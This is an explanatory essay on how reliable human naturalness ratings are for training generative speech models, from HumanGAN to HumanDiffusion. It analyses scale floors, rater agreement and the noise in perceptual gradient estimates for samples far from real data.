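# How reliable human perceptual ratings are as a training signal far from real data

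## How can people's ratings train a generative model, and why leave real data at all?

A generative model is a program that trains on existing examples, such as images or spoken sounds, and produces new ones. Engineers usually collect many recordings or pictures and adjust the model until its output resembles them. Since 2019, researchers at the University of Tokyo and partner institutions have also tried playing a model's sounds to people, asking how natural the sounds are, and adjusting the model according to the answers.

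People accept as natural many sounds that nobody has recorded, so their ratings might train a model to produce sounds it would never learn from its data. But ratings become less informative as the sounds get worse, and a model that moves away from its real examples may well produce bad sounds.

### Training against a discriminator

The model's generator is a neural network that turns random numbers $z$ into a sample $G(z)$, such as a sound. New random numbers give a new sample, and some samples come up much more often than others, so the generator defines a distribution $p_g$ over possible samples. Training normally aims to bring $p_g$ as close as possible to $p_{\text{data}}$, the distribution of real, recorded examples.

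Nobody can write $p_{\text{data}}$ down as a formula, so the comparison has to be indirect. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, proposed to train the generator against a second network, the discriminator. It takes in a sample $x$ and puts out a number $D_{\text{net}}(x)$ between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that $x$ came from the real data and not from the generator. They compare the generator to a team of counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. The pair of networks is a generative adversarial network, or GAN, and both halves train on the same quantity:

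$$\min_G \max_{D_{\text{net}}} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D_{\text{net}}(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D_{\text{net}}(G(z)))]$$

Training alternates between updating the discriminator and updating the generator. When updating the discriminator, the algorithm raises this quantity, which pushes $D_{\text{net}}$ towards 1 on real samples and towards 0 on generated ones. When updating the generator, it lowers the quantity by changing the generated samples so that $D_{\text{net}}$ is higher on them. Both networks are differentiable, so the algorithm can calculate the direction in which moving a generated sample would raise $D_{\text{net}}$ fastest. It uses that direction to update the generator's parameters, and the generator gets no other information about the real data.

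Goodfellow and colleagues also worked out where the procedure ends. For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator is

$$D^*_{\text{net}}(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x)}.$$

Substituting this into the training quantity gives $-\log 4$ plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between $p_{\text{data}}$ and $p_g$. This divergence measures how different two distributions are and is zero only when they are identical, so the only minimum is at $p_g = p_{\text{data}}$. The proof assumes networks of unlimited capacity, which real networks never have, but it establishes the method's target.

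A generator may produce a sound that any listener would accept as a human voice but that lies where $p_{\text{data}}$ is zero. The formula then gives $D^*_{\text{net}} = 0$, the same value that a burst of static would get, and training drives the generator away from both. A perfectly trained GAN reproduces only the distribution of its data. More recordings can widen that distribution, but the GAN will still be limited to it.

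### Listeners in place of the discriminator

Fujii, Saito and colleagues (2019), in *HumanGAN*, kept the generator and replaced the discriminator network with a crowd of paid listeners, a human-based discriminator. In their scheme $D(x)$ stands for acceptability: how natural people find sample $x$, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully). Training maximises the total acceptability of $N$ generated samples,

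$$V(G, D) = \sum_{n=1}^{N} D(G(z_n)).$$

The formula no longer has a term for real data, and training no longer includes a step to update the discriminator, because listeners already have their own standards. A voice that was never recorded counts as much as a recorded one if people find the two equally natural. Fujii and colleagues also suggest that a method that needs no real data for training might suffer less when a dataset over-represents some kinds of example.

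A listener's judgments can't be differentiated directly, so Fujii and colleagues use perturbation pairs, two versions of one sample shifted by equal and opposite random amounts. A listener hears both and marks which is more natural and by how much. From several such answers, the algorithm estimates the perceptual gradient, the direction in which acceptability rises fastest. The method therefore depends on the listener hearing a difference between the two versions. It also requires many comparisons, because the total is the number of samples times the pairs per sample times the training iterations. Even their very small demonstration (100 samples, five pairs each, four iterations) required 2,000.

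What should such a generator end up producing? Fujii and colleagues wrote of a "perception distribution". Ueda, Fujii and colleagues (2021), in *HumanACGAN*, an extension to several classes of sound, renamed it the human-acceptable distribution, and Ueda, Takamichi and colleagues (2023), in *HumanDiffusion*, gave it a formula:

$$p_{\text{human}}(x) = \frac{D(x)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \int D(x)\,dx.$$

Dividing by $Z$ makes the total probability one. Under this definition, a sound with acceptability 0.8 should occur twice as often as a sound with acceptability 0.4, however common either is among recordings. For $Z$ to be finite, acceptability has to fall to zero far from natural speech. If raters gave even slightly positive scores to noise across an unlimited space of noises, $Z$ would be infinite and the distribution undefined.

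All three papers also describe $D(x)$ as a posterior probability, but their listeners rate naturalness on a scale, so the definition may take the ratings too literally. Squaring every rating would keep each listener's ordering of the sounds but change $p_{\text{human}}$. The range of sounds that $p_{\text{human}}$ covers (roughly, those people accept at all) is more robust than its exact shape.

The HumanGAN objective also differs from this target. The sum of $D(G(z_n))$ is largest when every sample is at the most acceptable point, so a generator can score very well while covering almost none of the human-acceptable distribution.

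### One vowel on a plane

All three studies use nearly the same test bed, which is small because listening takes time. Fujii and colleagues took recordings of the Japanese vowel /a/ by 199 female speakers from the JVPD, a public vowel database. They used a vocoder, a program that breaks speech into parameters and can rebuild it, to extract a spectral envelope of 513 numbers for every five milliseconds of sound. The envelope describes how the voice's energy is spread over the frequencies, which is a large part of what makes an /a/ sound like an /a/. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of examples varies most, kept the first two components, and scaled each to mean zero and variance one.

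Every voice is now a point on a plane, with the average voice near the origin. Fujii and colleagues assume that real voices follow a standard two-dimensional Gaussian on this plane. If so, about 86 per cent of real voices lie within two units of the origin and about 99 per cent within three, which gives a rough idea of where real data ends.

To turn a point back into sound, they combined its two components with the most average speaker's pitch, breathiness and remaining components. This gave one five-millisecond frame, which they repeated 200 times to make one second of steady vowel. They played the result to listeners on Lancers, a crowdsourcing platform. Ueda and colleagues (2021) did much the same for /i/ and /e/, but averaged pitch and breathiness over all speakers. Ueda and colleagues (2023) returned to /a/.

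Researchers can measure acceptability everywhere on a plane and plot it, which they cannot do for full speech or photographs. That makes the test bed very useful for checking a training method, but it is far from speech as people normally hear it. The listeners judged a one-second drone with no words or melody, and none of the papers reports how much of the variation between voices the two components account for. The experiment also still uses real data, although the formula no longer includes it. Recordings define the axes and supply the copied features, and Fujii and colleagues redrew the generator's random starting parameters until its first output fell in a well-rated part of the plane.

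### Do people accept more than the data contains?

Before training anything, Fujii and colleagues tested the premise. They divided the plane into a grid, synthesised the vowel for the grid cells, and asked listeners to rate each sound from 1 (very unnatural) to 5 (very natural). They converted these ratings to acceptabilities of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and averaged them over at least five listeners for each cell. In all, 96 people took part. The region that listeners rated highly was wider than the range of the real voices.

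Ueda and colleagues mapped /i/ and /e/ with ratings from 105 listeners, again with at least five per cell. They asked how natural each sound was and whether it sounded like the vowel named on the screen. On both questions, listeners also accepted a wider range of sounds than the recordings covered.

The result is the same for three vowels, and it is hardly surprising, since people hear processed and synthetic voices every day. But the measurement is coarse, because with five listeners per cell, one person moving one step on the scale shifts the cell's value by 0.05. Neither study gives a threshold for acceptability or quantifies how much wider the accepted region is, so the reader has to compare a coloured map with a unit-variance cloud by eye.

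Another problem is that the "real data" here come from only 199 women. The same database also contains men and children, whose vowels may well fall outside the women's cloud, but neither study places them on the map. Part of the extra territory could therefore be voices that a broader collection would have included. Fujii and colleagues maintain that no amount of recording would close the gap, because people also accept voices that no human being has. That is plausible, but the maps can't separate the two explanations.

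Some support comes from vision, where it is easier to separate what is real from what people accept, because physics determines what is real. Perception researchers have known for decades that observers miss or tolerate large inconsistencies in lighting, shadows and reflections. *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (Fukiage, 2026) builds on that work with rendered scenes in which part of the image is mirrored so that, for example, shadows no longer match their objects. People rated the original and altered versions on a five-point scale, with about 26 ratings per item. People may accept a picture as natural even though no camera could take it, and a model that matched real photographs exactly would never produce that picture.

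Yet Fukiage's main result somewhat weakens the case for leaving real data. The study measured how much the prediction error of 25 open image and video generators rose when a scene was altered, and compared this rise with the drop in people's ratings. For the best models, the correlation reached 0.64 on the physical scenes and 0.84 on faces with eyes and mouth turned upside down. Fitting a model to images, without any ratings, seems to capture much of what people tolerate. It does miss some of it. For example, people noticed small mismatches in the colour of a reflection where the models' response fell. The agreement holds for differences between two versions of one scene, but raw prediction error did not track quality ratings across types of distortion, so it cannot readily replace $D(x)$.

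### Three studies, and an awkward position

The direct evidence on training a generator with perceptual gradients dates from September 2019, February 2021 and June 2023. *HumanDiffusion*, which estimates the gradients around real examples and moves samples along them, appears to be the latest work. Searches of preprints up to October 2026 found no successor, but they may have missed one because they didn't use a citation index.

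The closest related method is in *Zeroth-Order Optimization Meets Human Feedback* (Tang, Rybin and Chang, 2023). A person ranks several randomly perturbed versions of an image, and the algorithm computes a direction of improvement from the ranking. The algorithm doesn't train the image model; it only adjusts the random numbers from which the model generates one picture. Tang and colleagues did the ranking themselves. *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (2024) applies a similar idea to policies, the decision rules of a learning system. It treats people's preference between a policy and a slightly perturbed copy as local evidence of which changes would improve the policy.

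Other recent work trains the generator to increase a score. *HERO* (2024) converts an evaluator's choice of "good" and "best" images into a continuous reward for fine-tuning an image model. *Unsupervised Face-Masked Speech Enhancement* (2024) trains a generator to clean up speech spoken through a mask, using a trained quality predictor built with human participants. *Fine-Tuning Text-to-Speech Diffusion Models Using Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Chen, Byun and colleagues, 2025) tunes a speech model on naturalness scores.

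HumanGAN may lack successors partly because its perceptual gradient is useful only for a limited range of sounds. Within the range of the recordings, an ordinary GAN works without paid listeners, so ratings are worth their cost only outside it. But further out the samples get worse, and Ueda and colleagues (2023) report that people cannot distinguish samples that lie very far from what they accept. If the method is useful at all, it is useful in between, for unrecorded sounds that people still find natural. The HumanGAN objective does not confine the generator to those sounds during training.

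A GAN has a milder form of this problem. Early in training, when the samples are poor, the discriminator gives them a near-zero probability of being real, and the generator's part of the objective becomes almost flat. Goodfellow and colleagues instead train the generator to maximise $\log D_{\text{net}}(G(z))$, which leaves the end point unchanged and gives much stronger gradients. This works because the network's output still varies slightly between bad samples, and the logarithm magnifies that variation. If a listener gives both versions of a sound the lowest mark, the ratings contain no variation to magnify.

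## Why can raters not tell two very poor samples apart?

A listener who hears two very poor versions of a vowel can't reliably say which is more natural, even though anyone can hear that a hiss is not a buzz. *HumanDiffusion* (Ueda et al.) makes the broader claim that people cannot distinguish very poor samples. Taken literally, that is too strong, but only the narrower claim about naturalness matters for training.

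The paper supports this claim with intuition. It says in a footnote that two samples of extremely poor quality are intuitively difficult to evaluate, and its example in the text is sounds that no longer resemble speech. The experiment might have tested the claim, because its 150 listeners marked both members of about 6,000 perturbation pairs (100 real voices, three starting points around each voice, 20 pairs per starting point), many of them well outside the range of real voices. But the paper doesn't report how often listeners agreed about a pair, or how agreement changed with distance. It does report that the estimated gradient almost vanishes far from real voices, which fits the claim, but at least three different failures could produce that result.

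### Ties, random choices and split votes

A listener may give two very poor samples the same lowest mark, even if one is worse, because the scale has no lower mark to give. This limit is the scale floor. On Fujii and colleagues' five-point scale, a badly distorted voice and pure static could both end up with an acceptability of zero.

Or the listener may hear a difference that has nothing to do with naturalness. People can say which of two damaged vowels is closer to a real one because they know what the vowel should sound like. If both sounds are just noise, neither may be closer. The listener still has to give a rating, so they move the slider in an arbitrary direction.

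Listeners may also have good but different reasons for their choices. One might prefer the less harsh sound, and another the sound that keeps more of the vowel. Each would give the same answer if asked again, but their votes would split.

These explanations predict different data:

| Explanation | Marks for the two samples | Same listener, same pair again | Different listeners |
|---|---|---|---|
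| Scale floor | Equal, at or near zero | Equal again | Agree |
| No meaningful answer | Unequal, in a random direction | Often reversed | Agree only by chance |
| Different criteria | Unequal, in a direction typical of the listener | Same answer | Split into groups |

The average difference between the two marks can be close to zero under every explanation, so averages alone can't tell the explanations apart. Repeating some pairs, both with the same listener and with others, would help distinguish them. The explanation also determines whether hiring more listeners is worthwhile. If the choices are random, more listeners only give a more precise estimate of zero, but if the votes split 70 to 30, more listeners will show what the majority prefers, which may not be what the experimenter meant by "natural".

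### How large a difference does a listener need?

The difference in quality may also simply be too small to hear reliably. Perception researchers describe this with a psychometric function, which gives the chance of a correct comparison as a function of the difference in perceived quality. A common version assumes that a listener's impression of a sample varies from one hearing to the next, following a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the two samples differ in quality by $\Delta q$, then

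$$P(\text{correct}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta q}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The $\sqrt{2}$ is there because both impressions vary. With no difference in quality, the listener is right half the time, and as the difference grows the chance approaches one.

Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.1 on a quality scale from 0 to 1. In a region where quality changes quickly, the two members of a perturbation pair might differ by 0.1, and the listener then picks the better one 76 per cent of the time. Where quality is nearly flat, a perturbation of the same size might produce a difference of only 0.01, and the listener picks the better one 52.8 per cent of the time. Getting a majority two standard errors above an even split takes about 11 comparisons in the first region and about 1,250 in the second. HumanGAN collected five pairs per sample in each iteration,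 each perturbed in a different random direction.

The formula is about perceived quality rather than ratings, and two very poor samples can differ in perceived quality but get the same rating. A listener may clearly hear that one terrible sound is closer to a voice than another and still give both a zero. A better question could then recover the difference. But if very poor samples all sound equally unnatural to listeners, rewording the question won't help.

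### Why agreement about bad samples is misleading

Raters seem to agree very well about bad samples, and it is easy to mistake this for good data. Suppose that listeners mark a sample between 0 and 1 and that their average mark is $z$. No mark $u$ is greater than 1, so $u^2$ is never greater than $u$, and the variance of the marks cannot exceed $z - z^2 = z(1-z)$. It reaches this limit only when every listener gives either 0 or 1. The variance law of opinion scores says that the actual variance is a fixed fraction $a$ of the limit:

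$$\text{Var}(u) = a\,z(1-z).$$

Hoßfeld, Heegaard and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Definition of QoE Metrics* (QoE is "quality of experience"), state the law for a scale with any end points. They also prove that linearly rescaling the marks doesn't change $a$, so a value measured on a scale from 1 to 5 carries over to a scale from 0 to 1. But $a$ may change if people use a different scale in the experiment itself.

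In recent measurements, $a$ is roughly a fifth. Pieper and Voran (2026), in *A Mixed-Behavior Vote Model for Multimedia Subjective Quality Votes, Means, and Variances*, fitted the law to 16 sets of ratings of speech, images and video, and found values from 0.145 to 0.255. Their companion paper, *Bounds on Agreement between Subjective and Objective Measurements* (2026), cites a median of 0.24 over 28 earlier sets. The law is only approximate, because on a five-step scale, when $a$ is below 0.25, it predicts less variance near the ends than whole-number marks can have. Pieper and Voran therefore propose a more flexible curve, which is also zero at both ends.

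An average of exactly zero, the lowest mark, is possible only if every listener gave a zero. Their agreement is therefore little evidence of how they perceived the sound. Listeners who experienced it quite differently would still all give it zero if each found it bad enough.

Telling which of two samples is less bad takes far more of these marks when both are very poor. With $a = 0.2$ and different people marking each sample, samples with acceptabilities of 0.50 and 0.55 need about 160 marks each to put the difference at two standard errors. Samples with acceptabilities of 0.010 and 0.011 also differ by ten per cent, but they need about 16,600 marks each. The marks for each sample spread only about a fifth as widely as in the first pair, but the gap in acceptability is fifty times smaller.

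Raters can't tell two very poor samples apart because, near the floor of the scale, the gap between the samples' average marks shrinks faster than the noise. The variance law doesn't cause this failure by itself, since marks near the floor are less noisy, which should make the samples easier to tell apart. If the gap stayed at 0.05, with acceptabilities of 0.01 and 0.06, about 21 marks per sample would be enough, far fewer than in the middle of the scale.

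A scale with only a few steps turns most of these small gaps into ties. In *Bounds on Agreement*, Pieper and Voran model a vote on the five-point scale as four tosses of a biased coin, where the chance of heads is the sample's quality on a 0 to 1 scale and each head raises the mark by one step. In this model, when two samples have qualities of 0.4 and 0.8, the better one gets the higher mark 81 per cent of the time, the two tie 14 per cent of the time, and the worse one gets the higher mark 5 per cent of the time. At 0.02 and 0.04, where the better sample is still twice as good, those figures are 14, 79 and 7 per cent.

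These figures are calculated for two independent marks, so a listener who hears both sounds together may do better. Real votes also varied less than the model predicts in 17 of the 18 tests that Pieper and Voran examined. Pieper and Voran suggest that people may save the ends of the scale for the most extreme samples in the test. If so, the bottom of the scale doesn't correspond to a fixed level of quality, and a listener who hears only very poor sounds might spread them over more of the scale. Their data can't show whether this happens with noise-like sounds, because the tests used ordinary speech, images and video of varying quality.

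HumanDiffusion replaced the steps with a slider, which also has a floor. Ueda and colleagues point out that the average is a poor summary of marks near zero, because listeners can err upwards but not downwards. After sampling with the average failed to converge in preliminary trials, they estimated acceptability from the most common value instead. This stops a few stray high marks from making a bad sound look acceptable, but it also ignores a minority who may have heard some trace of a voice and who, close to the floor, may be the only informative listeners.

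In the *Mixed-Behavior* paper, Pieper and Voran treat votes with more than one peak as a sign that people perceive the same item in distinct ways. They calculate that such votes play a significant role if the fitted $a$ is above 0.54. It is well below that in all 16 datasets, so sharply divided opinion is probably uncommon in ordinary quality tests. Listeners could still often disagree strongly about which of two noises is better. Ratings of single samples would not show this, because ratings near the bottom of the scale have no room to form two peaks.

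### What happens when people can't recognise an image?

The nearest large experiment on unrecognisable material comes from vision. In *VisAlign*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2023) cropped photographs of animals or damaged them with one of 15 kinds of corruption, such as a change in brightness, at intensities from 1 to 10. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing platform, chose one of ten mammals or "None of the 10 mammals, uncertain, or unrecognizable". Each image got 134 answers.

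Lee and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.80 between workers and 0.91 between a worker's own ratings of identical images shown in the same session.

So people can agree very well about a set of images that includes badly damaged ones, at least when "unrecognizable" is among the answers. But if all 134 workers choose it for each of two images, their agreement is perfect and their answers still don't show which image is closer to looking like a zebra. The lowest rating on a scale hides differences in the same way. A worker may also choose "unrecognizable" when sure that the picture shows a truck, when hesitating between a tiger and a bear, or when seeing nothing at all. Some of the agreement may come from combining these cases into one answer.

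The difference between the two kappas also shows that workers matched their own earlier answers more often than they matched other people's. This would not be expected if every worker had been guessing from the same odds for each image, so part of the disagreement reflects stable differences between people. Memory could explain some of the extra self-agreement, because the repeats came within a session of 35 images. The stable differences may mostly be in how sure a person needs to be before naming an animal. In the open test set, workers hesitated mainly between two or more animals, rather than between one animal and abstaining, in only 8.5 per cent of cases.

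In VisAlign, people name images rather than rank them, and its kappas combine results for mild and severe damage, so it doesn't measure how well people rank two unrecognisable images. It does give an idea of how many raters are needed. Lee and colleagues chose 134 workers to keep the error within five percentage points, but their calculation assumes that one worker in eleven gives a particular answer. For an image that half the workers recognise, the margin of error is closer to nine points.

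### Do people disagree more when two items are close?

The psychometric function predicts that raters agree less when two samples are closer in quality, and a study of written reports gives this some support. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, asked five experts to rank six AI systems' answers to scientific questions. Each expert ranked three reports at a time, with ties allowed, and two experts judged every comparison. The experts agreed 55.3 per cent of the time on reports from the two top-ranked systems, which were close in quality, and 73.1 per cent of the time on reports from the best and worst systems.

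The difference is in the expected direction, but the evidence is weak. If the 600 pairwise comparisons were spread evenly over the systems, each percentage rests on about 40 comparisons, and the 18-point gap could partly be luck. The close pair was also at the top of the ranking. The two lowest-ranked systems would have been a more relevant test, but Hwang and colleagues give no separate figure for them. Even that test would have been limited, because a poor report is readable English, unlike static.

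Ties account for much of the disagreement. Hwang and colleagues counted a disagreement when one expert saw a tie and the other a winner. They write that giving half credit in such cases would raise overall agreement from 55.0 to 82.9 per cent. That can't be right as described, because half credit on the remaining 45 per cent could add at most 22.5 points. Full credit could produce the reported figure, and more than half of the disagreements would then be between a tie and a preference.

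The same experts also used different criteria. One expert's overall preferences followed their own judgments of relevance and completeness, while another gave much more weight to whether citations supported the claims. Hwang and colleagues conclude that a large part of the variation comes from each expert's own idea of a good answer. These differences produce split votes even among specialists reading competent text. People comparing two noises have much less of a shared standard, so different criteria may matter more there, but this study is not evidence of that.

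### Are comparisons better than marks at the low end?

Ueda and colleagues write that people are better at relative than at absolute judgments. They still asked listeners for an absolute mark for each sound because their method needs an estimate of acceptability as well as its gradient, and a comparison gives only the order. Listeners heard the two sounds of a pair together, so they could compare them, but they could also leave both sliders at zero.

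Good recent evidence supports the general claim about relative judgment. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had experts judge 150 Chinese paintings, 50 in each of three categories. Within each category, the same five experts both marked and compared the paintings. For every category and aesthetic dimension, the researchers turned each expert's marks into one ranking and their comparisons into another. Kendall's $W$, which is 1 when all experts produce the same ranking, averaged 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for marks. When they split the experts into two groups at random, the correlation between the groups' rankings was 0.836 for comparisons and 0.757 for marks. Experts still agreed more when comparing after the researchers equalised the number of judgments.

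The advantage of comparisons may not carry over to perturbation pairs. Each painting took part in about 24 comparisons per dimension, some of them with much better or much worse paintings, and an algorithm combined the results into a ranking. In HumanGAN and HumanDiffusion, raters compare a sample only with a slightly shifted copy of itself, so every comparison is close. The paintings were also a curated collection, and the results are averages over the whole range of quality. They cannot show whether comparisons keep their advantage among the worst paintings, let alone among items that nobody would recognise as paintings.

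Comparisons may separate very poor samples better than ratings do, depending on why the ratings fail. If listeners hear a difference in naturalness but can't express it on the scale, a forced choice should recover it, because it has no lowest score. This could be a large gain, since many pairs tie on a five-point scale. Comparisons also remove differences in how listeners use a scale, such as one giving 0.1 where another gives 0.3.

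If "more natural" means nothing for a pair of samples, forcing listeners to choose is worse than recording a tie, because it gives the algorithm a random preference that looks exactly like a real one. Allowing a "cannot tell" answer would avoid this. Comparing samples also won't make listeners agree if they use different criteria. Comparisons are therefore likely to extend the useful range to samples that are bad but still recognisable as failed voices, but there is little reason to expect them to work for pure noise.

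### What screening can and cannot fix

Some bad answers come from people who aren't paying attention. Lee and colleagues paid five cents for 35 images, which gave workers an incentive to hurry. So they mixed in pictures such as a clear photograph of a cup, and excluded every worker who called one a mammal. Crowdsourced studies probably need such checks to remove people who click at random.

Checks for careless raters work less well when the samples are very poor. As the paper describes the checks, a worker who chose "unrecognizable" for every image would pass all of them and would also rate repeated images with perfect consistency. Similarly, a listener who leaves every slider at zero looks no different from a careful one if all the sounds are terrible. The experimenter has to include some plainly good sounds to catch that listener. Rejecting people who disagree with the majority is riskier,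 because it would also remove attentive listeners who use a different criterion and make the remaining votes look more unanimous than opinion really is.

Even perfect screening has a limited effect. Suppose one listener in five answers at random. In the earlier example, the share of correct answers for an easy pair then falls from 76 to 71 per cent, and removing those listeners restores it. For the pair that differs by only 0.01, the share falls from 52.8 to 52.3 per cent. Screening recovers that half a point, but the remaining listeners are still almost guessing, however carefully they listen.

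## What happens to the gradient estimated from the ratings?

When listeners are almost guessing, the training algorithm still estimates a gradient from their answers. Depending on how the listeners fail, that gradient either points in a mostly random direction or is too small to move the sample.

### From answers to a direction

HumanGAN, HumanACGAN and HumanDiffusion all estimate the perceptual gradient by a method known as natural evolution strategies. For a sample $x$, it works as follows:

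1. The algorithm draws a random perturbation $\Delta$ from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$ in every dimension.
2. A listener hears $x+\Delta$ and $x-\Delta$. The answer is the difference in acceptability between them, a number from −1 to 1.
3. The algorithm multiplies this number by $\Delta$. The product points towards whichever version the listener preferred, and it is zero if the listener found them equal.
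4. After $R$ pairs, the algorithm averages the products and divides by $2\sigma^2$.

In one line, the estimate is

$$\hat g(x) = \frac{1}{2\sigma^2 R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\big[D(x+\Delta_r)-D(x-\Delta_r)\big]\,\Delta_r .$$

Suppose that $\sigma$ is 1, the perturbation is (−1, 0.5), and the listener finds $x+\Delta$ somewhat more natural and answers 0.5. This pair contributes (−0.25, 0.125) to the gradient estimate. If acceptability doesn't depend on the second coordinate, the 0.125 is due to chance. Over many pairs, such chance contributions cancel, because a perturbation is as likely to be positive as negative in that coordinate.

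To see why the average is a gradient, approximate $D$ near $x$ by its value, its slope and its curvature (the matrix $H$ of second derivatives):

$$D(x\pm\Delta)\approx D(x)\pm\Delta^{\top}\nabla D(x)+\tfrac12\Delta^{\top}H\Delta .$$

The value and the curvature term are the same for both versions, so they cancel in the subtraction and leave $2\Delta^{\top}\nabla D(x)$. Multiplying by $\Delta$ gives $2\Delta\Delta^{\top}\nabla D(x)$. The components of $\Delta$ are independent and each has variance $\sigma^2$, so $\Delta\Delta^{\top}$ averages to $\sigma^2$ times the identity matrix, and the product averages to $2\sigma^2\nabla D(x)$. Dividing by $2\sigma^2$ leaves the gradient. *Guided evolutionary strategies* (Maheswaranathan, Metz and colleagues, 2018) gives essentially this derivation. The two perturbations have to be equal and opposite because otherwise the curvature would not cancel.

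### The gradient of a blurred landscape

The approximation holds only for small perturbations, but an exact result holds for any $\sigma$. Define the smoothed acceptability as the average of $D$ over perturbed copies of $x$,

$$D_\sigma(x)=\mathbb{E}[D(x+\Delta)]=\int D(y)\,\varphi_\sigma(y-x)\,dy,$$

where $\varphi_\sigma$ is the density of the perturbations. In this integral $x$ appears only inside $\varphi_\sigma$, whose gradient with respect to $x$ is $\varphi_\sigma(y-x)\,(y-x)/\sigma^2$. Therefore

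$$\nabla D_\sigma(x)=\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}[D(x+\Delta)\,\Delta].$$

The other half of the pair contributes the same amount, because $-\Delta$ is as likely as $\Delta$. The expected value of $\hat g(x)$ is therefore exactly $\nabla D_\sigma(x)$. *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho and colleagues, 2017) describes the smoothed function as a Gaussian-blurred version of the original. Because of the blur, $D_\sigma$ has a gradient everywhere, even if $D$ has jumps, as it does when a listener has only a few marks to choose from.

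The natural gradient that gives the method its name makes little difference in the speech studies. *Natural Evolution Strategies* (2011) introduced a general framework that adjusts a whole search distribution along this gradient, which takes the distribution's shape into account. The speech studies keep $\sigma$ fixed, and in that case the natural gradient coincides with the ordinary one, as *Non-Differentiable Supervised Learning with Evolution Strategies and Hybrid Methods* (2019) points out.

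HumanGAN and HumanDiffusion divide by $2\sigma$, while HumanACGAN divides by $2\sigma^2$, which is correct. The error has no effect in the first two papers because both set $\sigma$ to 1. It would have doubled the estimates in HumanACGAN, where $\sigma$ was 2, though a smaller learning rate would have compensated. Anyone who reuses HumanDiffusion's formula with another $\sigma$ should correct it, because the method adds random noise of a fixed size at each step, and the size of the gradient relative to that noise determines where the samples end up.

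### A worked example

The following numbers are an illustration, not measurements. Suppose that acceptability on the vowel plane is

$$D(x)=\exp(-|x|^2/18),$$

so that it is 1 for the average voice and falls off equally in all directions. This is about as wide as the cloud of samples that HumanDiffusion eventually produced. Take $\sigma=1$ and $R=5$, as in HumanGAN, and let every answer be the true difference plus a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5, which is one step on HumanGAN's answer scale. If such a listener had to choose between two versions one unit either side of the sample, one nearer the centre and one further out, they would pick the better one 78 per cent of the time at distance 3, 64 per cent at distance 6 and 52 per cent at distance 9.

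Smoothing this $D$ gives $D_\sigma(x)=0.9\exp(-|x|^2/20)$. The expected gradient points towards the centre and has length $0.09\,|x|\exp(-|x|^2/20)$. The estimate also includes the listener's error, multiplied by $\Delta$ and divided by 2, which adds noise of 0.25 per component for one pair and $0.25/\sqrt5=0.112$ for five pairs.

| Distance from centre | Acceptability | Expected gradient | Noise per component, five pairs | Chance that the estimate points inward | Pairs for a signal twice the noise |
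|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.607 | 0.172 | 0.112 | 94% | 8 |
| 6 | 0.135 | 0.089 | 0.112 | 79% | 31 |
| 9 | 0.011 | 0.014 | 0.112 | 55% | 1,260 |

The noise is the same at every distance, but the gradient at distance 9 is only a twelfth as long as at distance 3. Averaging reduces noise only with the square root of the number of pairs, so estimating the gradient equally accurately at distance 9 takes about 150 times as many pairs.

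The table leaves out the randomness of the perturbations. Five random perturbations don't cover all directions evenly, so the estimate would be off even if listeners were perfect. *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Gradient Approximations in Derivative-Free Optimization* (Berahas, Cao and colleagues, 2019) calculates this error for a function with a constant slope. In $n$ dimensions with $N$ perturbations, the expected squared error is $(n+1)/N$ times the squared length of the gradient. For two dimensions and five pairs, that factor is 0.6, so the typical error is 77 per cent of the gradient's length. The error shrinks in proportion to the gradient, so it is no larger relative to the gradient for distant samples. Accounting for it adds about eight pairs to each row, for totals of about 16, 39 and 1,260.

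HumanGAN's samples did move towards higher ratings, although five pairs per sample look inadequate even at distance 3. This is probably because the generator has only 42 adjustable parameters (counting the usual bias terms) and every update combines the gradients of all 100 samples, or 500 pairs, so errors at different samples partly cancel. A few samples far from the real data might even move in the right direction because the others do. If most samples start that far away, however, their combined gradient contains little signal.

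The constant error of 0.5 is also an assumption, and an important one. It fits a listener who picks a side at random when unsure. According to the variance law, marks given to each version separately vary much less near the bottom of the scale. If they followed that law with $a=0.2$, a few dozen pairs would be enough at distance 9. But listeners would then have to give the two versions marks of about 0.03 and 0.004, and many would probably give both a zero.

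### When a careful listener reports no difference

HumanGAN's answer scale had five options, worth 1, 0.5, 0, −0.5 and −1. Suppose a listener makes no errors and always picks the option nearest the true difference in acceptability. The listener compares two versions of a sample, one a unit closer to the centre and the other a unit farther away. When the sample is 3 units from the centre, the true difference is 0.39 and the listener reports 0.5. At 6 units, the difference is 0.18 and the nearest option is 0, so the listener reports that the two versions are equally natural, although one has almost four times the acceptability of the other.

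Larger perturbations can still lead this listener to report a preference. At distance 6, about one random pair in six differs by enough for that, so the gradient estimate is often zero but not always. At distance 9, fewer than one pair in 15,000 does, so the algorithm would almost certainly receive five zeros and leave the sample where it was.

A less consistent listener would give a more accurate average. If their impression of the difference varied by about one step between hearings, they would sometimes report 0.5 and sometimes −0.5, with the correct sign slightly more often, and the average over many answers would come close to 0.18. Engineers add noise to signals before rounding for the same reason, and call it dither. A listener who answers "equal" whenever they are unsure provides no dither, and neither does one whose two marks are always zero.

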